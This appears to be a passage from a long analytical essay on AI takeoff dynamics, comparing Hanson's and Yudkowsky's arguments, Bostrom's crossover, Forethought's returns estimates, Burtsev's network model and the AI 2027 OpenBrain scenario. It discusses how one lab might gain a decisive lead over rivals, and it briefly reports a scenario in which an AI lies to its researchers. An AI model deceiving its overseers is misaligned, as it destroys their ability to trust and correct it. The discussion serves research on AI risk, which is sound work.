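2. Any one project makes only a small share of the parts it uses, and the surrounding economy supplies the rest. (This is the premise about the unit.)
3. Projects usually sell their improvements, which pays for further work, and tools that speed up research also speed it up for outsiders.

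Hanson concludes that no project can improve much faster than the rest of the world for long. According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he bases his first premise on the view that most of the value in tools lies in specific ones, and that both living things and industry progress through many small changes.

In the comments, Yudkowsky predicted that people would gradually disappear from some factories. Hanson agreed that automation would probably increase step by step, but added that a "high degree of automation need not induce a high degree of local production". Each group could automate a different part of the work and send its output to the others. In AI research, this would mean that the field becomes automated without any single lab closing itself off from the rest.

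Yudkowsky answered that an ordinary computer does hard calculations on its own chips, although sending them to distant specialised machines would cost very little. That fairly described most computing in 2008, but it is a poor guide to AI now, because chatbot users send nearly all of the calculation to a data centre.

### Yudkowsky: an AI could supply its own progress

Yudkowsky agreed that ordinary companies can't outgrow the rest of the economy. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped that better computer tools would help people make still better tools. Yudkowsky calculated that if a company creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work raises its overall progress by only 0.5%. For the hypothetical leading lab described earlier, which makes 60 of its 100 units itself, the same improvement would raise overall progress by 30%.

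He borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below. In research, k is the amount of further improvement that each improvement leads to. A project that gets most of its progress from outside has a low k, he wrote, as if only a small part of its uranium could take part in the chain reaction. One can put this as a formula:

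k for the project = s × K

Here s is the share of its progress that the project makes itself, and K is the value k would have if it made all of it. Suppose K is 1.5. A project that makes 60% of its own progress has a k of 0.9, so each improvement leads to further ones worth nine times as much in total, but the growth dies out. A project that makes 70% has a k of 1.05, and its growth sustains itself. The field as a whole makes all of its own progress, so if its labs share everything, its k is 1.5. The field's growth could then sustain itself even if no single lab made enough of its own progress to do the same.

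Yudkowsky therefore looked for technologies that would raise s. In *Total Nano Domination*, another of the 2008 posts, he considered factories that build things atom by atom, including more factories, and so need few suppliers. He noted that self-replication comes in degrees. A factory might make 50%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need an expensive chip from somewhere else, so no country need gain a sudden advantage.

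Yudkowsky thought races would become less stable as projects took over more of their own supply chains. He gave the example of computer emulations of human researchers running at 10,000 times human speed, for whom a 50-minute lead would be nearly a year of work. He granted that if most of each group's research still came from outside, a 50% advantage wouldn't grow much.

His argument for AI has these premises:

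1. An AI that does AI research uses each improvement to find the next, and the gains are large enough to keep k above 1.
2. The project makes most of its progress itself. (This is the premise about the unit.)
3. Rivals can't quickly use its improvements, because their AIs work differently or because the project keeps its findings secret.

Yudkowsky concludes that the first project to reach this point will keep extending its lead, even if it started only a few days ahead. Both men could accept the link between outside help and slow local growth, but they disagreed about how much outside help an AI project would need.

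Yudkowsky expects a single AI to match a large population partly because people work together inefficiently. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played an online game against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Team members could share ideas only by talking, whereas AIs could copy skills from one another. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum, which weakens the evidence. He also allows that adding scientists may not speed up science much because discoveries build on earlier ones, in which case millions of AI researchers would have the same trouble.

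### Why the leading country isn't far ahead

An apparent problem for Yudkowsky's view is that if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country with the most of it should pull further ahead every year. Yudkowsky (2013) answers in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced.

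Yudkowsky contrasts countries with species. Early humans moved steadily further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. If those improvements had spread, he argues, humans wouldn't have pulled far ahead. He infers that an AI whose improvements stay inside one project could behave like a species and extend its lead. In the most extreme case, a rival that starts seven days behind falls so far behind that the leader can shut it down. He doubts that the leader would sell a powerful discovery to a rival with different goals, since using it alone would be worth more.

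Yudkowsky describes two extreme scenarios, which the table summarises.

| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange between AIs | Designs differ too much to share improvements cheaply | AIs are similar enough to trade code and algorithms |
| Projects | A few, which publish little | A great many |
| Where an AI's progress comes from | Mostly its own changes to itself | Mostly other AIs and published research |
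| Best use of a discovery | Keep it | Sell it to many others |
| Leads | Grow very large | Stay small, because followers catch up cheaply |

Yudkowsky leans towards the local scenario, mainly because he expects very large returns when an AI reinvests its gains in its own intelligence. He writes that if a simple trick produced superintelligence within five seconds, no runner-up would find it in time, whatever else was true. This is correct, but the conclusion then depends on the size of the returns, which nobody had measured. He says that faster progress in open-source chess programs, which share algorithms, moved him significantly towards taking the global scenario seriously. Even in that scenario, people might be left out, because AIs can't easily pass new algorithms to human brains. The field would then be automated without any one lab pulling far ahead.

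The comparison with countries is mostly about what leaks out of the leader, and Engelbart's case is about what comes in. These can differ, because a lab can take in a lot and let out very little. Suppose a leading lab makes 60 units of progress a year, a follower makes 30, and both get the same 40 units from outside. If each keeps its own findings secret, the leader gains 30 units on the follower every year. If half of the leader's findings reach the follower, the gap stops growing. In the first case, the leader widens its lead even though 40% of its progress comes from outside.

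*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) explores how the leading AI country could come to produce more than 99% of global output. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. One LessWrong commenter, responding to the paper, argues that spying and leaks would decline sharply once no human held the important secrets. Full automation could reduce leaks from a lab in the same way, since its former staff would know less about its newest methods each month. RAND, a US research organisation, has modelled rival blocs of countries and finds that they converge under some conditions and drift irreversibly apart under others, though it treats many of the key factors as deeply uncertain.

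### Bostrom's crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the point at which a project starts to drive itself a name in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a post for a reading group on the book, sets out his model:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Crossover is the point after which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from people's work on it.

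In a simple version, outsiders contribute a constant effort P and the system contributes c times its own intelligence, I. Then

rate of change in I = (P + c × I) / R

where R is recalcitrance. Crossover comes when c × I exceeds P. Before that, outsiders set most of the pace. Afterwards, if R stays the same, growth becomes more and more nearly exponential, because each gain in I adds to the effort. Bostrom thinks recalcitrance will probably fall as well, which would make growth faster still.

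In Bostrom's definition of crossover, the "others" who work on the system include the lab's own researchers. The reading-group post restates crossover as the point when a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs. In its example, if Google made its search 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. The example counts the staff as part of the project, so a company could reach crossover with all its people still at work.

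The invented labs are useful again for comparing Bostrom's version with lab automation. Each lab made 100 units a year before its staff left. In both rows of the table, AI agents now do 80% of what the staff did.

| | From its AI | From outside | AI's share | Past crossover? | Loss | Loss if also closed off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, whose staff made 60 units | 48 | 40 | 55% | Yes | 12% | 52% |
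| Follower, whose staff made 20 units | 16 | 80 | 17% | No | 4% | 84% |

Both labs pass Cotra's 25% test, but only the leader is past crossover, and even the leader slows by half when outside work stops. A closed-off lab that keeps its pace must be past crossover, because people do none of its new work. A lab can reach crossover without being automated, for instance if AI does most of its research but the work stops whenever nobody is there to choose the next project.

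Speeding up the leader's agents also raises their share of the total. If they became ten times as productive, they would account for 480 of 520 units, or 92%, even though outsiders supplied as much as before. But if inside and outside work depend on each other, losing the outside 8% could still stop the lab.

The reading-group post considers Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff weak. Bostrom argues that interest and investment will rise once AI reaches human level. The post accepts this but points out that effort on all kinds of projects rises without any project coming close to supplying as much of its own inputs as the world does. The post also compares two model projects, each a tenth the size of the world and growing at the same speed at first. The one that supplies all its own inputs takes off far sooner than the one the world helps, which doesn't reach crossover until it is as large as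 the world.

### Hanson's later replies

In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book, Hanson asked how one small project could innovate faster than everyone else combined. Better software may help people make better software, but it helps people outside the project nearly as much as those inside. A project that keeps its gains secret stops others from building on them but gives up the money it could have earned by selling them.

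In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, about a future economy of emulated human minds, Hanson criticizes a version of the scenario in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI architecture and quickly improves from there (the passage is reproduced in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he writes that very uneven advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare, and that all three together are rarer still. One reader of that essay objects that the first two go together, because an AI able to improve itself would make progress uneven. If so, multiplying the three probabilities would understate the chance of the combination.

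The point about revenue is weaker now than in 2014, because AI companies sell the use of their models to the rest of the economy while keeping their training methods secret. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that many companies sell products and keep trade secrets, though he thought this gave them only a small advantage over the rest of the world, which supplied most of their progress. In some cases in RAND's model, wide use of a bloc's AI funds more investment and increases an early lead.

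### Evans and colleagues: intelligence as a city

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that the idea of a single mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Primate intelligence grew with group size, language let people build on what others had learned, and writing and bureaucracy produced institutions that could do more than any member understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, kept grain accounts without grasping their role in the wider economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with a far larger number of AI agents, so that intelligence grows "like a city".

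They also cite their own research on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose written reasoning often resembles a discussion in which different voices question and correct each other. Encouraging this behaviour made the models more accurate, and training that rewarded only correct answers also increased it.

Evans and colleagues don't cite Hanson or Yudkowsky, and their short article doesn't measure how much labs depend on one another. The history it recounts supports Hanson's view that large gains come from many contributors. But a discussion inside one model takes place in a single lab, and a company could run a whole society of agents on its own computers. Yudkowsky imagined something similar in 2013, when he compared a fast AI to "an entire human civilization in a locked box". Evans and colleagues' conclusion holds only if the members of the society work for different organisations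 that exchange results. They expect people to remain part of the society, but their examples all come from periods when nothing could replace people.

### Evidence from language models since 2020

The language models released since OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 bear on several of these premises. Yudkowsky expected differences in design to make it hard for AIs to share improvements, and so far he has mostly been wrong. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer, and DeepSeek took most of V3's pre-training methods from elsewhere. Yudkowsky also wrote that in the local scenario an AI would relearn lessons from a large dataset more easily than it could take them from another AI. Distillation removes much of this difference, because the model learns from a dataset of another model's answers.

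Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than more hardware. Mertens and colleagues estimate that extra computing power contributed far more to recent models than the efficiency gains that developers shared. This is evidence against a small team overtaking the world with one idea, but weaker evidence against a large company overtaking it. Yudkowsky said he couldn't rule out an AI that ran on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning.

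Hanson's premise about many separate parts has also held up poorly. A comment under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him calling it reasonable that people would have to write knowledge into AI systems by hand until the systems could learn by reading. He was defending Cyc, a long-running project to encode knowledge this way. Language models instead learned from raw text, and one network can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems. Hanson could reply that millions of people wrote the text, so the surrounding economy still supplied most of the knowledge. That is true of how the models came to exist, but the text is part of the stock, and a closed-off lab would keep its copy.

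Hanson's premise that ideas spread quickly between projects has mixed support. Rivals released similar models within months of OpenAI's o1, which fits the premise, but some labs now publish less.

The evidence on whether the unit that matters is a single lab or the whole field comes from labs whose researchers are still mostly human. These labs have taken a great deal from outside, as Hanson would expect, but Yudkowsky was writing about AI systems that do the research themselves. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each gain in AI ability raises research productivity by about 60% of the amount needed for progress to accelerate by itself. Read loosely, that is a k of 0.6, where 1 is the threshold. If it describes the whole field, a lab that produces 60% of its progress itself has a k of only 0.36. AI's contribution to research would have to grow about 1.7-fold for the field to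 reach 1, and nearly threefold for that lab to do so.

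## Eth and Davidson's estimate: data on the whole field applied to one laboratory

An automated laboratory keeps speeding up only if its AI systems improve faster than new improvements get harder to find. Researchers can already estimate from past progress how quickly the difficulty rises. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this for the research organisation Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their evidence comes from whole fields of research, but they apply it to a scenario usually set inside one company.

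Eth and Davidson imagine AI systems that could replace any remote R&D worker at the companies building the most advanced AI, and call them ASARA, short for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation. They then hold computing hardware constant and ask whether software progress alone would keep getting faster. They call that outcome a software intelligence explosion.

### The returns parameter r

Eth and Davidson reduce the question to one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when AI gains an ability that helps research as much as that would.

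Their toy example starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes three-quarters as long as the one before, efficiency mathematically becomes infinite after eight months.

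Progress stays at a constant rate when each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last, because the workforce has also doubled. In that case r is 1. More generally, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer. Even then, if the first doubling took a month, software would improve roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long, and the month shrinks to 19 days, then 12, then fewer than eight. This can't go on for ever, since r must fall to zero as software approaches whatever physical limits exist.

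### Where the estimates come from

One estimates r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research. Eth and Davidson rely most on Epoch AI's study of image recognition, which measured research by the number of researchers in the field. They also report Epoch's central estimates for four other areas and add their own rough figure for algorithms in general.

| Area | Estimate of r |
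|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure compares a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution with it. Their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. With hardware fixed, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because growing compute may have produced some of the past gains.

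Davidson and Thomas Houlden narrowed this to a median of 1.2 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the 1.4 for image recognition and double it, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI. They then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new scales of hardware on which to find easy improvements. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse as software matures.

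Eth and Davidson's range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial boost from automation. The adjustments rest mostly on judgement. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps would give an estimate of r below 1.

### Whose research counts

Epoch's r for image recognition describes what happened when the number of people working on it doubled across the whole field. Davidson and Houlden likewise ask how many times software has doubled each time the number of human researchers has doubled. But their scenario begins when a single AI developer uses ASARA internally and replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. If that developer does a fifth of the field's useful research, doubling its output raises the field's total by only a fifth.

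Eth and Davidson make a similar comparison when they count researchers. They calculate that a company able to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. They compare this with perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide who do AI software research. They note that the vast majority of those people don't work on the most advanced systems, which suggests that a headcount overstates how much useful research people outside the company do.

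Neither counting papers nor counting a lab's own staff and compute solves the problem. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the first misses what academics contribute to labs, while the second leaves out the outside research a lab uses.

The same record of software progress can give an r above or below 1, depending on how research input is measured. Ho and Whitfill's lab-based growth rates imply that algorithmic efficiency triples each year while staff grows about 2.3-fold and compute 3.7-fold. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives an r of about 1.3. Counting compute as two-thirds of the research input, as their figures suggest, gives about 0.95. If the number of researchers in the whole field had grown half as fast as the labs' own staff, dividing efficiency growth by the field's growth would give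 2.6.

Estimating r from a lab's own data also means counting progress from outside as the work of its staff. If the lab has been growing faster than the field, as the leading labs probably have, the estimate will be too low for research as a whole. But an estimate from the field's data will be too high if most of the useful work happens in the fast-growing labs.

### One laboratory's share of the research

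An illustration, which is not from either Forethought paper, shows how much the choice of unit (one lab or the whole field) can matter even if r is right. It assumes that contributions from inside and outside a lab add up. Let s be the share of the useful research behind a lab's progress that the lab does itself, and let m be the factor by which automation multiplies the lab's own output. The lab's pace before automation is 1.

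If outside work still arrives at its old rate, the lab's progress is

1 − s + s·m

If the lab is closed off, its progress is

s·m

A closed-off lab therefore needs m to reach 1/s just to keep its old pace. It must multiply its output by five if it did a fifth of the research, or by about 1.7 if it did 60%.

| m | s = 0.2, outside work arrives | s = 0.2, closed off | s = 0.6, outside work arrives | s = 0.6, closed off |
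|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

A lab that did a fifth of the research (s = 0.2) and now does ten times as much (m = 10) progresses only 2.8 times as fast. Closing it off from the rest of the field lowers this multiple by 0.8 whatever the value of m, so the proportional loss shrinks as the lab speeds up. At m = 10, the loss is 29% for this lab but only 6% for a lab with s = 0.6.

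Nobody has measured s for a frontier lab. Barnett counted 17 methods in DeepSeek's V3, five of them DeepSeek's own, which would make the lab's s about 0.3 if every method mattered equally. A leading lab with good unpublished methods probably has a higher s.

In the same illustration, outside work also affects whether the lab's progress accelerates. Suppose that r is 1.2 for a single lab as well as for the field, and that m rises in proportion to the lab's software. While outside work arrives at a constant rate, progress accelerates only if r multiplied by the AI systems' share of the research is above 1. At s = 0.2 and m = 10, AI supplies 2.0 of the 2.8 units, or 71%, so the product is 0.86. After the jump to 2.8, the lab's progress would therefore slow down for a while. But m would keep rising as the software improved, and progress would begin to accelerate once m passed 20. With s = 0.6,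 this would happen at an m of about 3.3.

In the closed-off lab, AI does all the new research, so the product is 1.2 from the first day. The lab's progress accelerates immediately but starts from 2.0. Accelerating progress is therefore a poor sign of which lab is moving faster.

### What reaches a rival

Suppose that a rival receives everything produced outside the leading lab, including its own work, and a fraction φ of what the leader produces. The rival's progress is

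1 − s + φ·s·m

With s = 0.2 and m = 10, the rival's pace is 0.8 + 2φ, which is 0.8 if nothing leaks, 1.8 if half does and 2.8 if everything does.

If half the leader's work leaks, the rival goes twice as fast as it did before the leader automated, when its speed would have been 0.9. It still falls behind faster, because the leader's lead now grows by 1.0 per unit of time instead of 0.1. Leakage would have to rise from 50% to 95% to keep the lead growing at its old rate. So a lab that automates would pull away even if it became noticeably worse at keeping secrets.

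Delay matters too. If all of the leader's work leaks but the rival takes three months to use it, the rival always lacks the leader's latest three months of research. At s = 0.2 and m = 10, the leader makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in six.

A leader that closes itself off could lose its lead. In this example it moves at 2.0, and a rival that still receives everyone else's work matches that speed if 60% of the leader's findings leak and exceeds it if more do. A leader with a small share of the research therefore has a strong reason to keep reading other people's papers while publishing little of its own.

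Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could commit to avoiding AI systems that would speed up software progress "across the entire field of research" beyond a threshold such as five times the recent pace, unless they had taken specific precautions. A secretive lab could exceed that speed while the rest of the field carried on as before. At s = 0.6 and m = 10, with no leakage, the leader moves at 6.4 and everyone else at 0.4. If the commitment covered only the field's pace, the company could keep it and still make the rapid progress it was meant to prevent.

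### Duplicated work and limited compute

Some outside research duplicates what the lab has already done. If the lab had already found half of what it reads in other people's papers, it would lose only the other half without them. Its effective s would be 0.6 rather than 0.2, and at m = 10 its closed-off pace would be 6.0 rather than 2.0. But this counts only discoveries the lab made during its normal work.

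Other considerations point the opposite way. If inside and outside work multiply rather than add, the lab's pace is m to the power s. At m = 10, that is 1.6 for the lab with s = 0.2 and 4.0 for the lab with s = 0.6, even with outside work still arriving. Cunningham and colleagues give a related example in which AI improves only one of two necessary parts of training. If each part uses half the compute, making one part ten times as efficient reduces total compute by 45%, and further improvements to that part can never bring the reduction above 50%. Outsiders may be working on the part that the lab's agents can't improve.

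Limited compute for experiments is probably the most important reason to doubt a large m. Davidson and Houlden consider a company with 900 times as much research labour (30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast) but the same number of chips. They give labour and compute equal weight, so the faster thinking multiplies progress by about 5.5. The extra researchers multiply it by only 2.8, because researchers working in parallel partly repeat one another's work. The combined effect is to multiply progress by about 15.

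The other methods they considered mostly gave estimates between 10 and 28. One was a survey of five researchers, whose answers for overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements before full automation. If 8 applies to the lab's own research, a lab with s = 0.2 progresses at a rate of 2.4 with outside work and 1.6 without it.

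Their calculation also assumes that labour can replace compute fairly easily. The earlier formula for software developers, with compute in place of human effort, shows what happens if it can't. With equal weights and an illustrative σ of 0.7, 900 times the labour multiplies output by about 4.5, and unlimited labour by about 5. A closed-off lab with s = 0.2 needs an m of 5, so it could barely keep its old pace even with unlimited AI researchers.

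Nobody knows the right value. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Closing a lab off from the rest of the field makes its compute shortage worse, because it would have to use its own chips to repeat work that university groups and other companies do on theirs. Eth and Davidson answer the general worry about compute by pointing to experiments that need less of it. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This works for gains that follow a smooth trend, but less well for improvements like the Transformer, whose advantage grew with scale.

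Adding more agents may not help much either. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that outside programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements at little expense at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, well before human work stopped producing gains. The test covers one narrow task, and the agents started with the improvements those programmers had already found.

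### A model that fits a firm or an industry

Eighteen months after Eth and Davidson's report, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the feedback with a model that treats AI capability separately from efficiency. To find out whether progress accelerates by itself, they multiply the strengths of the loop's three links:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability from efficiency > 1

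The return to research is r in a different notation. They put it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. For the last term they use 6.5, the number of points models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index when training compute grows about 2.7-fold. They assume that efficiency helps as much as compute. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, which gives the threshold of 15% more research productivity per index point.

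Their 9% estimate of the actual figure is based on reports from Anthropic's engineers that they became four times as productive between two Claude models 16 points apart. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is much too high, so the loop is probably even further below the threshold than 9% suggests.

The numbers that go into this estimate come from different units.

| Input to the estimate | Whose data |
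|---|---|
| Efficiency triples each year | Language models from many developers |
| Staff grow two- to threefold each year | Frontier labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Compute roughly triples each year | All the world's AI chips |
| Productivity rose fourfold | Anthropic's engineers |

Yet Eth and Davidson's worked example concerns a single firm. They write that Anthropic would cross the threshold if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, made its research 15% more productive. That would be right if Anthropic did all the research behind its own efficiency gains. A lab that did only a fifth of the research behind its gains would need a productivity increase of about 77% per point when the loop started, although the requirement would fall as AI did more of the research whose results reached the lab.

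Looking at one laboratory instead of the whole field has the opposite effect on money and chips. In a fuller version of the model, better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. A growing firm can buy more chips without greatly affecting their price, as Cunningham and colleagues note. The whole industry can't, because it must wait for factories to make more. This feedback is therefore stronger for one firm than for the field, and a lab that depends heavily on outside research might still accelerate by outbidding its competitors for chips.

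The calibration is also sensitive to recent changes inside labs. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of their growth rate because they don't know how much labs spend on it. If including it raised the growth of research inputs from threefold to fivefold a year, with efficiency still tripling, the return to research would fall to about 0.7 and the threshold would rise above 20%.

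Cunningham and colleagues expect that a rapid acceleration could open large gaps in capability between firms that started close together. This expectation doesn't come from their calibration, because their equations have no term for a rival.

### When only the whole field can sustain itself

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues developed the mathematics that Cunningham and colleagues use to model several feedback loops at once. The paper models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. It covers sectors rather than competing companies, but the same mathematics can describe a network of labs.

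Mikhail Burtsev's model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* does exactly this. For a single lab, he defines a reproduction number:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain left after testing, training and release into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder (a different σ from the one for labour and compute). Like Yudkowsky's k, R has to be above 1 for improvement to sustain itself. Spending more on research makes progress faster but doesn't by itself change R, so a lab could be improving quickly without getting any closer to self-sustaining improvement.

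For several labs, Burtsev adds the gains that each receives from the others. In an invented example, two labs each have a reproduction number (R) of 0.7 and gain 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither can sustain the acceleration alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. If they become more secretive and the transfer falls to 0.2, the combined R is 0.9 and the acceleration dies out.

This shows a weakness in the leakage formula, which holds everyone else's research constant. In Burtsev's model, a rival uses what it learns from the leader to do better research, and some of that research comes back to the leader. Secrecy therefore slows the leader's own future progress as well as its rivals'.

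Burtsev compares three illustrative networks. The table gives the time until the first lab or bloc reaches AGI, and the further time until one reaches superintelligence (AI far above human ability).

| Network | Research effort | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed labs that share little | 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem with strong sharing | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
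| Competing global blocs | 1.2 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

In the closed network, the leading lab starts exactly at the threshold and the others start below it, so the labs' capabilities gradually diverge. No lab in the open network could sustain itself, yet the network takes less than half as long as the closed one to get from AGI to superintelligence, with 20% less research effort. Burtsev chose all these values to show how the mechanisms work, not to forecast. He lists the transfer of improvements between organisations among the quantities that researchers still need to measure.

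## OpenBrain in AI 2027: how far one company could pull ahead

Burtsev's closed labs diverge because the leader can sustain its own progress and the others can't. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes such a leader in detail. OpenBrain, a fictional American company with rivals 3–9 months behind it, automates its research during 2027 and has superintelligence by December. The project made up the company to avoid singling out a real one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project, and Eli Lifland did much of the forecasting.

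### How OpenBrain gets ahead

In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world and training its models to be good at AI research above all else. By early 2026 the company is making algorithmic progress 50% faster with its new system, Agent-1, than it would without AI. Competitors match OpenBrain's older public model, and one of their models can be downloaded by anyone. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. By January 2027 the newest version of Agent-1 could double the company's pace of algorithmic progress, and its successor, Agent-2, can triple it.

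OpenBrain keeps most of the gains because it uses its best models before anyone else can. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says OpenBrain's internal models are often at least a few months ahead of what the public can see. A rival can buy OpenBrain's previous model while OpenBrain does its research with the next one.

China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in the scenario, and in mid-2026 its best company is about six months behind. The government brings the country's leading researchers into one group that shares methods, data and chips. The group still falls behind on algorithms because its weaker models help its researchers less. Chinese spies then steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to a summary by the AI Futures Project, China is only a few months behind when OpenBrain discovers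 that its AI has been lying to its researchers.

### The progress multiplier

The scenario measures OpenBrain's gains with the progress multiplier. If the multiplier is 5, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI systems newer than 2024. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments but not for growth in computing power, which the scenario treats as the source of about half of AI progress. If compute kept growing at the same rate as before, a multiplier of 5 would make overall progress three times as fast.

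The multiplier also measures speed relative to human researchers. Suppose that human researchers would halve the cost of training a certain model every year, and would reach physical limits after five to ten more halvings. With a multiplier of 100, AI systems would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days and then stop.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) set out four milestones in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assume that OpenBrain reaches the first in March 2027 and gets no extra computing power for training. The dates in the table come from the ending in which the company keeps racing.

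| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Date in the scenario | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding of the company's best engineer, 30 times as fast, with 30 copies for every human researcher | 5 | March 2027 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best researcher, at the same speed and in the same numbers | 25 | August 2027 | 19 years |
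| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far better than the best human's | 250 | November 2027 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human | 2,000 | December 2027 | – |

The human-only time is how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI help. Kokotajlo and Lifland are very unsure of these numbers. Their 80% interval for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

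AI 2027 builds the multiplier of 25 in steps. It first imagines that everyone at OpenBrain works 30 times as fast, which leaves each person with a thirtieth of the chips per hour of work. Based on informal polls, it guesses that research with a tenth of the compute goes at 40% of its usual speed. This implies about 22% for a thirtieth, so progress would be about 7 times as fast. Having 30 copies of everyone multiplies this by only 3, because experiments still compete for the same chips. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies it by 2.5, a factor based on the answers of eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI 2027 then roughly halves the result, to 26, because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

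A different method, which multiplied guesses about separate improvements such as better-chosen experiments, gave 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland set this estimate aside because it felt too high. Davidson and Houlden's median for a similar company was 8, though they assumed the researchers would be only as good as the existing staff.

The early part of the scenario has held up fairly well. METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had doubled by autumn 2026. If algorithms are half of progress and AI caused all of the acceleration, that would imply that AI made algorithmic progress about 3 times as fast, as Agent-2 does in January 2027. The caveats on METR's estimate apply here too.

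### Humanity's years and one company's speed

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the human-only time by the multiplier to turn these numbers into dates. At a constant multiplier of 25, nineteen years of human-only work would take about nine months. The multiplier rises towards 250 along the way, so their simulation gives a median of about 0.3 years.

The two numbers describe different groups of people. The human-only time is how long "humanity" would take with a fixed number of researchers who are not allowed to use the superhuman coder. The multiplier compares "the leading AGI project" with AI to the same project without it.

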